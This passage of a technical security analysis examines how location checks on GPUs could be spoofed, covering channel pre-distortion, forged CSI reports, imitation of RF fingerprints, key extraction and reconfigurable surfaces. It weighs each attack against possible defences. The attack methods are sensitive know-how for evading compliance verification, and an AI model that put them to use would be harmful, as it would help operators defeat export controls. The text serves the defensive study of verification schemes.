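where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $J_0$ is a Bessel function, a wave that starts at 1 and dies away. It first reaches zero at 0.38 wavelengths, which engineers round up to half a wavelength. The wavelength is the speed of light divided by the frequency. At 2.4 GHz it is 12.5 centimetres and half of it is 6.2, while at 5 GHz the figures are 6 and 3 centimetres.

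One slot in a standard server rack is 4.4 centimetres high, so moving a server up by a single slot could change its fingerprint completely at 5 GHz. The fingerprint changes more gradually with distance where one direct path dominates, for example if the anchor hangs from the ceiling in view of the antenna. Once the new fingerprint is no longer correlated with the original, the size of the mismatch doesn't depend on distance, so a server in the next rack can mismatch as much as one in another country.

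### Enrolment and comparison

*Fingerprints in the Ether* (Xiao, Greenstein and colleagues, 2007) describes the comparison as a statistical test, which works as follows when an anchor is the receiver.

1. At enrolment the anchor receives a known training sequence from the chip's radio module. It estimates the channel at $M$ frequencies and stores the result as a list of complex numbers, $a_1,\dots,a_M$. This list is the CSI vector.
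2. At a later check the anchor measures the same frequencies again and obtains $b_1,\dots,b_M$.
3. The anchor's oscillator starts each measurement at an arbitrary phase, which turns all the entries by the same angle. The anchor estimates that angle as $\phi = \arg\sum_m b_m a_m^*$ (the star reverses the sign of a number's phase) and turns the stored vector to match.
4. It computes the squared distance between the two vectors, measured in units of the noise power $\sigma^2$:

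$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\,b_m - a_m e^{j\phi}\right|^2$$

5. If $L$ exceeds a threshold $k$, the chip fails the check.

If nothing has moved, the two vectors differ only by noise, and $L$ follows a chi-square distribution with $2M$ degrees of freedom. The verifier can choose a false-alarm rate and calculate the threshold from it. With five frequencies, an unmoved chip scores 10 on average, and a threshold of 23.2 wrongly fails it in one check out of a hundred on average. A transmitter in a different place raises the average score by the squared difference between the two true channels, divided by $\sigma^2$. The test detects it more often as that term grows.

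Neal Patwari and Sneha Kasera developed a variant that uses delays instead of frequencies. Their "link signature" is the channel's impulse response, which lists the signal's strength at each delay. The University of Utah Research Foundation's patent on it, *Robust location distinction using temporal link signatures*, describes two corrections that the receiver makes before comparing signatures. It sets the delay of the first arrival to zero, because its clock is not synchronised with the transmitter's. To resist attacks, it also scales every signature to the same total size. This removes the effect of transmit power, as taking differences between anchors does for signal strength.

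The receiver keeps a history $\mathcal{H}$ of several signatures and compares a new one, $\mathbf{h}$, with the nearest of them:

$$d = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}\min_{\mathbf{g}\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{g}\rVert$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average distance between signatures already in the history, so a link in a busy room is allowed more variation than one in a quiet room. If $d$ is below the threshold, the receiver accepts the new signature and adds it to the history. Several receivers can also average their values of $d$ and compare the average with one threshold.

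### The first experiments

Xiao and colleagues tested their comparison in a computer simulation of one office floor, 120 metres long and 14 metres wide. A ray-tracing program calculated the reflections at 5 GHz. The receiver stood in the hallway, and the researchers placed a legitimate transmitter and an impostor at every pair of points on a 20-centimetre grid in each of four rooms at the far ends of the building, about 375,000 pairs in all. With five frequencies spread over 100 MHz, a transmit power of 100 milliwatts and the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, the test rejected more than 95% of impostors.

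Raising transmit power improved detection the most. Using more than five frequencies helped little, and in most cases so did widening the band beyond 100 to 200 MHz. Results were worst for the two rooms farthest from the receiver, because the signal was weaker relative to the noise. The simulated building never changed, so only noise could distort a fingerprint. In a real hall, moving a rack would also change the fingerprint, and extra power would not correct for that. The grid spacing also exceeded three wavelengths, so the simulation did not test whether a receiver can distinguish positions 3 centimetres apart.

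In *Robust location distinction using temporal link signatures*, Patwari and Kasera (2007) measured more than 9,000 real link signatures and reported a higher detection rate and fewer false alarms than earlier methods. These measurements are better evidence than a simulation that real rooms produce distinguishable channels. However, the results compare methods with one another, and a verifier could not use them to predict the error rate among metal racks.

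### Drift

A fingerprint depends on the room as well as the chip's position in it. Moving a rack removes some reflections and adds others, an open door lets energy escape, and a person walking past interrupts several paths for a second or two. Channel-based authentication relies on the surroundings changing slowly. A data hall has fewer people than an office, but technicians replace equipment there, and a new cabinet has a lasting effect on the fingerprint.

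Early studies found that channel drift was manageable in at least some settings. In *Using the Physical Layer for Wireless Authentication in Time-Variant Channels*, Xiao, Greenstein and colleagues (2008) extended their test to fixed terminals in a changing environment, and their preliminary results suggested that variation sometimes improved performance. In *Advancing Wireless Link Signatures For Location Distinction*, Zhang, Firooz and colleagues (2008) cut false alarms by modelling how signatures change over time. In *You are facing the Mona Lisa*, Sen, Radunović and colleagues observed that Wi-Fi channel responses vary with time and movement but keep a core structure stable enough to recognise a spot.

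Each of these approaches allows some deviation from the enrolled fingerprint, which a forger can exploit. Suppose that in the five-frequency test above, the signal is 1,000 times stronger than the noise (30 dB), and a new rack changes the channel by an amount that carries a tenth of the signal's energy. The honest chip now scores about 510 against a threshold of 23.2, so it fails every time. To bring the false-alarm rate back to 1%, the verifier has to raise the threshold to a little over 600.

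A radio in an unrelated position would typically score several thousand, so the check can still detect a chip that someone has simply moved, even with the higher threshold. But the higher threshold makes forgery much easier. An imitation needed an error below about 0.3% of the signal's energy to have an even chance of passing under the old threshold, whereas one with an error of 10% almost always passes under the new one.

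Re-enrolment avoids the wide threshold, but someone has to decide when a change is innocent. If the system automatically adds every accepted measurement to the history, the operator can shift the baseline in small steps, each within the limit, until the history contains a fingerprint that would have failed against the original enrolment. The attack on Skyhook's database exploited the same kind of automatic updating. The operator can also manipulate the enrolment itself. Patwari and Kasera's method divides by the variation in the history, so keeping doors and people moving during enrolment makes the later test more lenient. The patent assumes that nobody is attacking while the receiver records the history, and a chip verifier would have to be present to ensure that.

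Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *PhyFinAtt* that a person can deliberately disturb a hardware fingerprint just by moving. The fingerprint was a set of small phase errors that receivers extract from CSI and that differ between Wi-Fi cards. The attacker moves around near the direct line between the two radios, where a body affects the signal most, and uses feedback on link quality to avoid interrupting normal communication. In experiments in several real settings, honest devices no longer matched their stored fingerprints, and authentication accuracy dropped significantly.

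A chip operator could use PhyFinAtt to make honest checks fail, but not to make one place look like another. Enough unexplained failures could persuade a verifier to relax the threshold, or to stop treating a failure as a sign that the chip has gone. The experiment used a hardware fingerprint that researchers had selected for its stability across locations and environments. A channel fingerprint is probably easier to disturb because it has to depend on the room. Huang and colleagues proposed a defence that limits how much the CSI may fluctuate during a measurement. It would expose someone pacing between the radios, but not a cabinet wheeled into place before the check, because the cabinet would cause no fluctuation.

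### Forgery by pre-distortion

The Utah patent argued that an attacker trying to impersonate another transmitter cannot measure the signature of that transmitter's link without being exactly where the receiver is. It also argued that any signal the attacker sends must pass through the attacker's own channel, which differs from the legitimate one. It concluded that an attacker can change its signature but cannot produce any signature it chooses.

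That conclusion is wrong for a sender who knows its own channel. Let $X$ be the training sequence at some frequency, $H$ the real channel from sender to receiver and $H_t$ the channel that the sender wants the receiver to find. If the sender transmits $X\,H_t/H$ instead of $X$, the signal that arrives is

$$Y = H\cdot\frac{H_t}{H}\,X = H_t X$$

The receiver divides by the $X$ it expects and obtains $H_t$, because the real channel has cancelled out. In the time domain, the sender adds weighted, delayed copies of its own signal to imitate reflections that don't exist.

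Fang, Liu and colleagues developed and tested this attack in *Virtual Multipath Attack and Defense for Location Distinction in Wireless Networks* (2016). They first simulated it with a public set of more than 9,300 channel measurements from a furnished indoor space. One pair of radios served as attacker and receiver, and the attacker tried to imitate the measured channel of a different transmitter. When the signal was 100 times stronger than the noise, the receiver's estimate was very close to the target channel. The set includes five measurements of each link. For the attacker's own link, four of them differed from the fifth by distances between 0.05 and 0.23. A threshold that accepts all of these genuine readings must also accept any forgery that comes equally close.

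The team then built the attack on software-defined radios, whose signals a computer can shape freely. The attack produced the chosen channel at the receiver with a success rate of 95.0%. This refutes the general claim that a sender cannot choose its fingerprint. However, the experiment used small laboratory radios, so the success rate does not estimate the chance of deceiving an anchor in a data hall.

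The attacker in this work needs to know the training sequence, the real channel to the receiver and the target channel. Communication standards publish the training sequence. The attacker learns the real channel by listening to the receiver's periodic location inquiries, because a radio channel is the same in both directions. Without this knowledge, the attacker can still choose arbitrary weights and give the receiver a random false estimate. That would be enough to fake a movement, but not to imitate an enrolled position.

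An outsider would have serious difficulty learning the real channel. A chip operator, however, had the radio module at the approved position on the day of enrolment and could have measured the channel then, if the anchor transmitted. An anchor that never transmits would remove this option, which is the easiest way to learn the channel. The operator could instead put its own receiver beside the anchor, but under the half-wavelength rule, a receiver even 10 centimetres away would measure a different channel.

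Pre-distortion is also limited by the sender's power, which may be too low at frequencies where the real channel almost vanishes and $H_t/H$ becomes very large. A forger could move its antenna a few centimetres to find a better channel. Signing the messages doesn't prevent the attack, because an operator could filter the signal after it leaves the module's radio without altering the message. This filter doesn't change the paths the signal takes through the room, whereas a reconfigurable surface would forge a channel by changing them.

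Fang and colleagues also propose a countermeasure, which is to add a second receiver or antenna in a different place. The forged signal cancels only the channel to the first receiver. It reaches the second through a different channel, so the two channel estimates are inconsistent. In their experiments, this detected more than 91.2% of forgeries, and with a carefully chosen threshold the false-alarm rate fell to zero. The receivers don't need to know the true channels in advance.

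The defence relies on the attacker being unable to adjust its signal in enough ways to match every receiving antenna. With one transmitting antenna, an attacker can set only one complex number at each frequency, which is enough to match one receiving antenna. With as many transmitting antennas as the verifier has receiving ones, it could in principle match them all, provided it knew the channel between every pair. Signal-strength checks can be defeated in a similar way, by adjusting the signal separately for each anchor. Forging the channel's shape is harder because the attacker must get phases right as well as powers, and must learn more channels for each extra anchor.

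### Forged reports

If the anchor transmits and the chip's module measures, the operator may not have to shape a signal at all. It can alter the CSI that the module reports. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SecCSI*, built a general model of such false reports in Wi-Fi networks, where an access point asks its users what channel they observe. They stack the users' true channels in a matrix $\mathbf{H}$ and the reported channels in a matrix $\mathbf{F}$, and write

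$$\mathbf{F} = \mathbf{P}\mathbf{H}$$

If everyone reports honestly, the forgery matrix $\mathbf{P}$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a network with one honest user and one forger, the honest user's row is still $(1, 0)$, but the forger's row contains the two weights used to mix the honest user's channel with the forger's own in the false report.

Liu and colleagues showed that three known attacks fit this form. In the first, a false report stops the access point from keeping two users' data apart, so the forger receives the other user's data. In the second, the forger reports a channel that looks different from a neighbour's, so the access point schedules the two together at the expense of a third user. The third uses a reconfigurable surface to make the channel differ between the two directions, which disrupts the creation of secret keys. None of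 the three is meant to fake a location, but a module that reported the fingerprint of a place it had left would be using the same form of attack to do so.

The model assumes that the forger can overhear the targeted user's genuine reports. To spoof a location check, the operator would need the enrolled fingerprint or a recent report from a radio in the right place. Encrypting reports would stop outsiders from collecting them, but not an operator who can read them inside its own equipment. The model can also describe almost any false report, so fitting a matrix to one set of reports does not reveal a forgery. The verifier needs some independent knowledge of $\mathbf{H}$, which Liu and colleagues obtain by secretly varying the channel with a surface that the access point controls.

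If the module signs its reports, the operator would instead have to distort the anchor's signal before it reaches the module's antenna, which again requires knowing the real channel and the target.

### False angles

Receivers with several antennas can also measure the angle at which each copy of the signal arrives and estimate the angle at which it left the transmitter. Together with the delays, this allows a single receiver to calculate a position without any enrolment. If $\Delta\ell$ is the extra length of a reflected path over the direct one, and $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_T$ are the angles between the two paths at the receiver and the transmitter, the distance is

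$$d = \frac{\Delta\ell}{2}\left(\cot\frac{\alpha_R}{2}\,\cot\frac{\alpha_T}{2} - 1\right)$$

With an extra length of 10 metres and both angles at 40 degrees, the transmitter is 33 metres away. If an attacker can make the receiver estimate 80 degrees at the transmitter's end, the calculated distance drops to 11 metres.

*Channel State Information-Free Angle Spoofing for Differential Localization Privacy* (Lyu and Mitra, 2026) proposes a way to cause such errors without knowing the channel. The transmitter mixes the signals across its antennas so that the paths appear to leave at angles it chooses. Lyu and Mitra intend this to protect people from eavesdroppers trying to locate them, and a receiver that shares a secret with the sender can reverse the mixing. In simulations with eight antennas at each end, the eavesdropper's error exceeded half the true distance in about 99% of cases, compared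 with about 61% when the angles were altered with an earlier method from the same research group.

Lyu and Mitra's method hides the transmitter's position but doesn't imitate a chosen one. The method picks the false angles at random, and the sender doesn't know the true ones, so it can't predict which distance the receiver will calculate. The altered signal would fail to match an enrolled fingerprint. The angle of arrival also stays correct, so only the distance is wrong. Two anchors in different places could therefore locate the transmitter where their lines of arrival cross, without using the calculated distances.

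## Identifying the transmitter by its hardware imperfections

An emitter fingerprint identifies a radio wherever the radio is, so it gives no location by itself. It also provides no information about the GPU if the operator can separate the GPU from the radio.

### How an identity can support a location claim

Recognising a radio gives evidence of its location only when an anchor at a known position picks up the signal, because the radio must then be within range. The operator can extend that range by amplifying the signal or using a directional antenna, but detection would usually still rule out another city.

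A radio's fingerprint is evidence of the chip's location only if the radio is bound to the GPU. Otherwise, the operator can ship the GPU abroad and leave the genuine radio behind, with no need to forge its fingerprint. If separating the two destroys them, the operator has to ship both and put a substitute transmitter near the anchor. The substitute could still relay valid signatures from the chip abroad, but fingerprinting gives the verifier a chance to notice that the transmitter has changed.

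A substitute radio has to transmit with its own oscillator and amplifier. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a widespread belief that this limits the effect of replayed signals. The difficulty of forging a fingerprint therefore matters most in designs that already bind the radio to the chip.

### Where the fingerprint comes from

Zhang and colleagues write the signal that a receiver captures from transmitter $k$ as

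$$y(t) = R\big(h(t) \ast F_k(x(t))\big) + n(t)$$

Here $x$ is the ideal signal, $F_k$ is the distortion from the transmitter's hardware, $h$ is the channel, $R$ is the distortion from the receiver's hardware, and $n$ is noise. The symbol $\ast$ stands for convolution, which adds up the delayed copies that arrive by different routes. Only $F_k$ belongs to the transmitter. Replacing an anchor changes $R$, so the verifier may have to enrol every radio again.

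The receiver measures the frequency error of the transmitter's oscillator relative to its own oscillator, and both oscillators drift with temperature. An attacker can easily forge this error by shifting the output frequency of a software-defined radio.

Another source of distortion is the way a transmitter builds its signal from two components a quarter of a cycle apart, the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components. The circuits for the two never match exactly. If $\epsilon$ is the amplitude mismatch and $\varphi$ the phase mismatch, the transmitter sends

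$$s = \alpha x + \beta\bar{x}, \qquad \alpha = \cos\varphi + j\epsilon\sin\varphi, \qquad \beta = \epsilon\cos\varphi - j\sin\varphi$$

where $\bar{x}$ is $x$ with the sign of its phase reversed. In a perfect transmitter $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0. Otherwise, each frequency above the centre of the band produces a faint mirror image below it, and the reverse. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and $\varphi$ is one degree, the image is between 25 and 26 dB weaker than the signal.

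The amplifier also distorts the signal by flattening its peaks. A simple model of the amplifier's output is $s = a_1u + a_3u|u|^2$, where $u$ is the input. The last term grows with the cube of the amplitude, so it affects the strongest parts of the signal most, and it leaks some energy into neighbouring frequencies. Receivers can compensate for all these errors when they decode data, so ordinary products work despite them.

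### From a signal to a verdict

Identification begins with a recording of part of a packet. In *Improved RF Fingerprint-based Identity Verification*, Reising, Tyler and colleagues used the preamble, the first 16 microseconds of a Wi-Fi packet. The preamble is nominally the same for every sender, which makes it easier to attribute differences to the hardware. They corrected the oscillator's frequency error before doing anything else with the recording.

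The verifier then has to separate the transmitter's distortion from the channel's. *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels* (2024) notes that changing channels often distort fingerprints and reduce identification accuracy. It combines a fingerprint designed to resist these effects with transfer learning, which adapts a trained model to new conditions. Some systems skip explicit separation and train a neural network on the raw signal, relying on it to learn which differences come from the hardware.

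Next, the system reduces the signal to features it can compare. Reising and colleagues calculated how the energy of each preamble was spread over time and frequency, and divided this picture into 212 patches. For each patch, and for the whole picture, they computed the variance, the skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and the kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are), which gave 639 numbers per preamble. Other systems may use different features, because there is no agreed method for extracting them. Khan and Siddiqui (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Feature Extraction Techniques Using I/Q Imbalance in RFFI*, list standardising feature extraction among the significant challenges that remain. Until the method is standardised, an error rate measured on one system will be a poor guide to the error rate of another.

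The final decision can use closed-set classification or identity verification. A closed-set classifier assigns every signal to one of the radios it was trained on, however poor the match, so it always misidentifies an unknown radio as a known one. Identity verification compares the signal only with the stored fingerprint of the claimed radio and can reject the claim. A chip check should use verification, because the chip's attestation already supplies a claimed identity.

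### What controlled conditions allow

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested fingerprinting on smartphones while controlling both the signal and the channel. They used special SIM cards and a base-station emulator to make trusted phones transmit identical signals, and stored the results in a library. According to AIP Publishing's *Ensuring Smartphones Have Not Been Tampered With* (2026), the system was more than 95% accurate on current phones from the leading manufacturers, and the results were stable over time.

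According to NIST's *Dataset for A Robust, Over-the-Air Test Bed for Radio-Frequency Fingerprinting*, the phones operated in a 4G configuration, and the algorithm used either of two measurements. One was the error vector magnitude, which is how far the received data symbols lie from their ideal positions. The other was the signal's spectrum outside its assigned band, where amplifier distortion is visible.

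The 95% is for identifying a phone's model, not the individual phone. *Dataset for Radio-Frequency Fingerprinting Millimeter-Wave Commercial Off-the-Shelf Cellular User Equipment* describes similar model-level work on 5G phones. Such a check could expose a substitute transmitter of a different make, but it would miss a second module from the same product line, which an operator could probably buy. The researchers still need standard test conditions, more automation and a larger library that covers differences between manufacturing batches.

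The test equipment chooses what the phone transmits, which is the most useful idea for a chip check. An anchor could likewise set the signal and power a module transmits, so that every measurement is comparable with those taken at enrolment. It could not control the channel as the laboratory did, because the operator owns the hall.

### The principle of forgery

Khan and Siddiqui describe hardware imperfections as inherently difficult to clone or spoof. In principle, however, a forger can cancel its own hardware's distortion in the same way that pre-distortion cancels a radio channel. Let $F_t$ be the distortion of the target radio and $F_a$ that of the forger's. The forger feeds its transmitter the signal

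$$x' = F_a^{-1}\big(F_t(x)\big)$$

and what leaves the antenna is $F_a(x') = F_t(x)$, as if the target had sent it. The forger needs a good recording of the target, a way to learn the effect of its own hardware, and equipment precise enough to reproduce small errors.

In *Attacks on Physical-Layer Identification* (2010), an early study of such attacks, Danev, Luecken and colleagues replayed recorded signals and also tried to reproduce the features that an identification system extracts. *Evaluating the Security of Physical-Layer Identification Systems* (2013) cites their work and a study by Edman and Yener as showing that wireless signals can be forged with arbitrary waveform generators, which are laboratory instruments that output any waveform a computer specifies. Reising and colleagues objected that Danev and colleagues had used a high-end generator and a strong signal without specifying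 its signal-to-noise ratio, so the attack did not show what cheaper equipment could do.

### Imitation with ordinary equipment

Reising and colleagues tested whether an attacker using two commercial software-defined radios, costing $4,000 and $470, could imitate each of eight Wi-Fi adapters of the same model. The attacker replayed recorded preambles, reconstructed them with an autoencoder (a neural network that learns to reproduce its input), or altered its own preambles with a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one neural network modifies signals while another learns to distinguish them from the target's, and each improves by competing with the other.

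The two radios, eight targets and three methods gave 48 attacks. The researchers counted an attack as rejected if the system accepted no more than 10% of the forged preambles. They compared several ways of preparing the signals, always after scaling them to equal energy:

| Preparation of the signals | Rejected, $4,000 radio | Rejected, $470 radio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal energy only | 19 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
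| Matched filtering | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Selection of the most informative patches | 17 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

Matched filtering was the most effective defence. It compares each part of the received preamble with an ideal copy, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise before the system extracts any features. It raised the number of rejected attacks from 42 to 45, while the system still recognised every genuine adapter at least 94% of the time. The three attacks that still succeeded all used the cheap radio to imitate the same adapter, with acceptance rates of 23%, 44% and 47%. Choosing the most informative patches, also intended as a defence, made the system easier to deceive. In the worst case it accepted 83% of the forgeries.

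Before adding matched filtering, the team had also trained the system on a "decoy", a second radio of the same model as the attacker's. With decoys, the system rejected every attack from the $470 radio, but some from the more expensive radio still succeeded. Reising and colleagues considered decoys impractical in real deployments. A verifier would also have to guess which radio the operator would use.

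A verifier can improve on these results by collecting more packets, for example by recording 100 preambles and requiring 75 to match. In the test of the cheap radio with matched filtering, genuine adapters matched at least 97% of the time and the best forgery 47%. If errors on different packets were independent, this rule would nearly always distinguish genuine adapters from the forgery. But if one accepted packet were enough to pass, an attack with a 10% acceptance rate would have a 65% chance of passing within ten tries.

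The experiment placed every transmitter about 2.4 metres from the receiver and used signals only eight times stronger than the noise. Fingerprinting typically performs poorly at that level, so a nearby anchor with a stronger signal might do better. The experiment also used only eight adapters, which is few compared with the number of modules in a data centre. Reising and colleagues called for tests with 30 to 50.

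Fresh challenges would not have stopped these attacks, because the system examined only the preamble and the attacker attached new random data to each forged one. A chip could sign a new challenge in the data part of the packet while the operator's transmitter supplied an old or artificial preamble. A verifier could close this gap by also fingerprinting the data part, although variable data makes it harder to separate the hardware's effects from the content.

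### Attacks on neural networks

*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* shows how a neural network can fail when it has to make that separation by itself. Four software-defined radios acted as legitimate transmitters, a fifth as the attacker and a sixth as the receiver. They were in a laboratory, up to 18 metres apart, with no direct paths between them. A network trained on raw signals carrying random data reached 99.95% accuracy on its training data. On data collected later, with the transmitters in another position, it mistook device 4 for device 3 in 98.7% of cases.

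Replay succeeded in 95.96% of cases. The study describes its attack data as recordings from the attacker's own receiver, about 2 metres from the legitimate one, so this figure may not include the distortion that retransmission would add. The other attack is more instructive because the attacker did not try to copy any device's hardware. The attacker used its own radio to send the same fixed frame as the legitimate devices, and the network identified it as device 4 in 98.06% of cases. With random data instead of the fixed frame, the share of cases with the most common identification fell to 48%. The network had apparently learned the content of the frame and the receiver's surroundings as well as the hardware errors.

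Because this was a closed-set classifier, every stranger's signal had to pass as one of the four devices. The researchers tried to correct this by rejecting any signal for which the network's confidence was below 0.95. That stopped only about 5% to 21% of the attack signals, depending on the data sent. The way networks calculate confidence helps to explain why. A network gives each known device $k$ a score $z_k$ and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

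$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Scores of 8, 2, 1 and 1 give the top device a probability of 0.996. Scores of −2, −8, −9 and −9 give the same probability, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. A signal can therefore match every known radio badly and still receive a confident identification.

Checking the signal against a single claimed identity would have blocked much of this attack, because an impostor that the network nearly always identifies as device 4 can't pass as device 2. But an operator with many registered modules could use its substitute transmitter for whichever one the network confuses it with. The study recommends processing the signal before it reaches the network, for example by estimating the I/Q mismatch from repeated symbols, so that the network receives less information about the channel.

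### An accomplice who checks the forgery

A fingerprint that resists channel effects gives more consistent results, but it can also help a forger. A forger normally can't see what the verifier's receiver measures, so can't tell whether an imitation is good enough. If the fingerprint looks the same from every position, an accomplice with a receiver elsewhere can check the imitation.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, simulated this attack. The fingerprint they targeted uses the logarithm of the signal's power at each frequency $\omega$:

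$$\log P(\omega) = c + 2\log|S(\omega)| + 2\log|H(\omega)|$$

Here $S$ is the transmitted signal with its hardware distortion, $H$ is the channel and $c$ is a constant. The receiver subtracts the average over all frequencies. This removes the channel term only if the channel is equally strong at every frequency. Xu and colleagues treat the term as removed, but reflections in a room usually make the channel's strength vary with frequency.

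The accomplice knew both the fingerprinting method and the receiver's classifier. It compared the forger's signals with the target's and reported the differences, which the forger used to train a neural network that modified its signal. In the simulation, the ten legitimate transmitters and one attacker differed only in their I/Q mismatch.

The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time under most of the conditions tested, but its success depended on the channel. Without a direct path between transmitter and receiver, it succeeded 97.4% of the time in one simulated office, but only 0.2% in an office with stronger reflections and 12.4% in a vehicle setting. With a strong direct path, it succeeded almost 100% of the time in all three. Xu and colleagues attributed the failures to severe fading. Metal racks that block the direct path might hinder a forger in the same way, but they might also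 distort the genuine radio's fingerprint.

The defences that Xu and colleagues suggest remain untested. A verifier could train its classifier on forged signals, or the legitimate transmitter could add secret disturbances that only the intended receiver can remove. The disturbances would hamper an eavesdropper, but a chip operator has the transmitter itself and could record and forward its output.

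### Advantages of a chip operator over an outsider

These experiments assume the attacker must collect the target's signals over the air. A chip operator can instead record the module's signals by cable for weeks before shipping it abroad. It can also place its own receiver near the verifier's anchor, without needing an accomplice. Reising and colleagues note that radios of the same make and model have the most similar fingerprints, so an operator with thousands of identical modules could search for the one that best matches the one it shipped abroad.

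Keeping the verifier's classifier secret from the operator offers limited protection. Xu and colleagues say that an attacker could train a substitute model on intercepted signals. They also cite an attack by Karunaratne and colleagues (2021) that needed only the receiver's accept-or-reject decisions. According to Reising and colleagues, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time once the signal was about 30 times stronger than the noise. The attacker's radio was the same model as the legitimate ones, which made imitation easier, but a chip operator could arrange that too. A verifier can withhold these decisions from an attacker by reporting results late and for a whole series of checks.

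### Extracting the chip's key

Attestation identifies the GPU only while the chip's private key stays secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) argue that an operator with physical access might be able to extract the key. It belongs to Nvidia's Confidential Compute system, which isn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks. Tee and Happel name focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as possible tools, but don't report anyone using them to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU.

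An extracted key would be more useful to the operator than a relay, because a decoy device with a copy of the key can answer immediately from the approved site. Extraction is probably expensive, and if every chip has its own key, an operator who moves 10,000 chips has to extract 10,000 keys.

### Fingerprinting the GPU itself

Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a fingerprint of the GPU's own hardware, obtained by running a program on the GPU rather than from radio signals. In this program, the GPU's many processing blocks race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they do so depends on small manufacturing differences, and the list of values that each block reads forms the fingerprint.

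The verifier sends a random number, called a seed, with each request. The seed determines which threads take part in the race and how long each one waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint and the operator can't reuse an old answer. Before the sale, the manufacturer runs the program on each chip with many seeds and stores the results. Later, the verifier sends one of those seeds, compares the answer with the stored one and times the reply.

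Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, with ten runs for each of two seeds on every GPU, or 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and the other two as later checks. The closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right GPU in 98.8% of cases (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they made two runs per check and kept the better match, accuracy was 100%, with a lower confidence limit of 98.5%.

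This result is promising, but the test was small. As in a closed-set classifier, the test matched each GPU to the closest one on record, and every GPU tested was on record, so the accuracy figures don't show how often an unrecorded GPU would pass. Fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied widely. Tee and Happel say researchers still need to test whether the fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and temperature changes, and whether an operator could simulate a chip fast enough to answer without the real one.

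The length of each run is also a problem. A run lasts about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who could make it 1% faster, for instance by overclocking the chip, would gain 29 milliseconds. Light can travel more than 4,000 kilometres and back in that time, so the gain could hide that much extra distance to the chip. Registration would also be slow, because each seed works for only one check. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, registering enough seeds for daily checks over five years would take almost 12 hours on every GPU.

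A radio check could use this fingerprint instead of the key to identify which GPU answered, but a relay could forward the fingerprint just as it forwards a signature.

### Unintended emissions

A GPU has no radio, but its circuits emit weak electromagnetic fields as they switch. *Intrinsic Physical-Layer Authentication of Integrated Circuits* (Cobb, Laspe and colleagues, 2012) applied emitter fingerprinting to chips. Reising and colleagues credit it with introducing identity verification to replace closed-set classification. A US Air Force patent application by members of the same team, *Intrinsic Physical Layer Authentication of Integrated Circuits* (Baldwin, Cobb and colleagues, 2013), describes the equipment. A sensor captures the chip's emissions, and software extracts distinguishing features and trains a classifier on them.

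Such a fingerprint comes from the chip itself, so removing a radio module wouldn't defeat it. But it is hard to detect from a distance. Close to a small source, the magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 10 centimetres away receives a signal 60 dB weaker than one at 1 centimetre. A GPU also sits under a metal heat sink in a metal server, often beside other GPUs that emit similar signals. An anchor on the ceiling would have little chance of picking out one chip, so the sensor would have to be inside the server.

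The short range could help bind the radio to the chip. If the radio module contained the sensor, recognising the GPU's emissions would suggest that the module and the GPU were within centimetres of each other. The operator might leave the module at the approved site and play recorded emissions into its sensor. To make that harder, the verifier could send a challenge that changes what the GPU computes, and therefore what it emits. Engineers would have to test whether a small sensor can still recognise one GPU as its computation changes, and whether the operator can produce convincing emissions with other hardware.

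## How reconfigurable surfaces forge a radio channel

A reconfigurable surface changes what a receiver measures without altering the transmitter or its signal. The radio module sends its normal packets, with a valid signature and its own hardware imperfections, and the surface changes the paths some of their energy takes to the anchor. Attestation and emitter fingerprinting offer little protection against this because the chip and the radio are genuine.

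### A panel of switched reflectors

The surface is a flat circuit board covered with many small, identical reflectors, called elements. In the most common design, each element switches between two states. One state reflects a radio wave unchanged, and the other shifts the reflected wave by half a cycle, or 180 degrees. This shift turns peaks into troughs, which is the same as multiplying the reflected wave by −1. A small controller sets the elements, and the full list of their states is called a configuration.

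Most of the measurements below come from one open-source design. It has 256 elements in a 16 by 16 grid, is about 36 by 25 centimetres and works in the 5 GHz Wi-Fi band. Some companies already sell reconfigurable surfaces.

*A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive surfaces, which only reflect signals, from active ones, which also amplify them but need more power and more complex hardware. A passive surface generates no signal of its own, so a search for an unauthorised transmitter won't find it. It can be detected only as a change in the channel, which a blocked path or a faulty radio could also cause. The survey found few publicly documented security incidents outside the laboratory, so the evidence on these attacks comes from prototypes and simulations.

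### The term that the surface adds

Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, divide the channel between a transmitter and a receiver into three parts ("metasurface" is another name for a reconfigurable surface):

$$H = H_{\text{static}} + H_{\text{event}} + H_{\text{meta}}(c)$$

Each term is a complex number, or a list of them if the receiver measures several frequencies or antennas. $H_{\text{static}}$ contains the direct path and the reflections from walls and other fixed objects. $H_{\text{event}}$ contains the paths that depend on whatever is happening in the room, such as reflections from a person walking through it. $H_{\text{meta}}(c)$ is the surface's contribution when its elements are in configuration $c$. For a surface with $L$ elements it is

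$$H_{\text{meta}}(c) = r_1H_1 + r_2H_2 + \dots + r_LH_L$$

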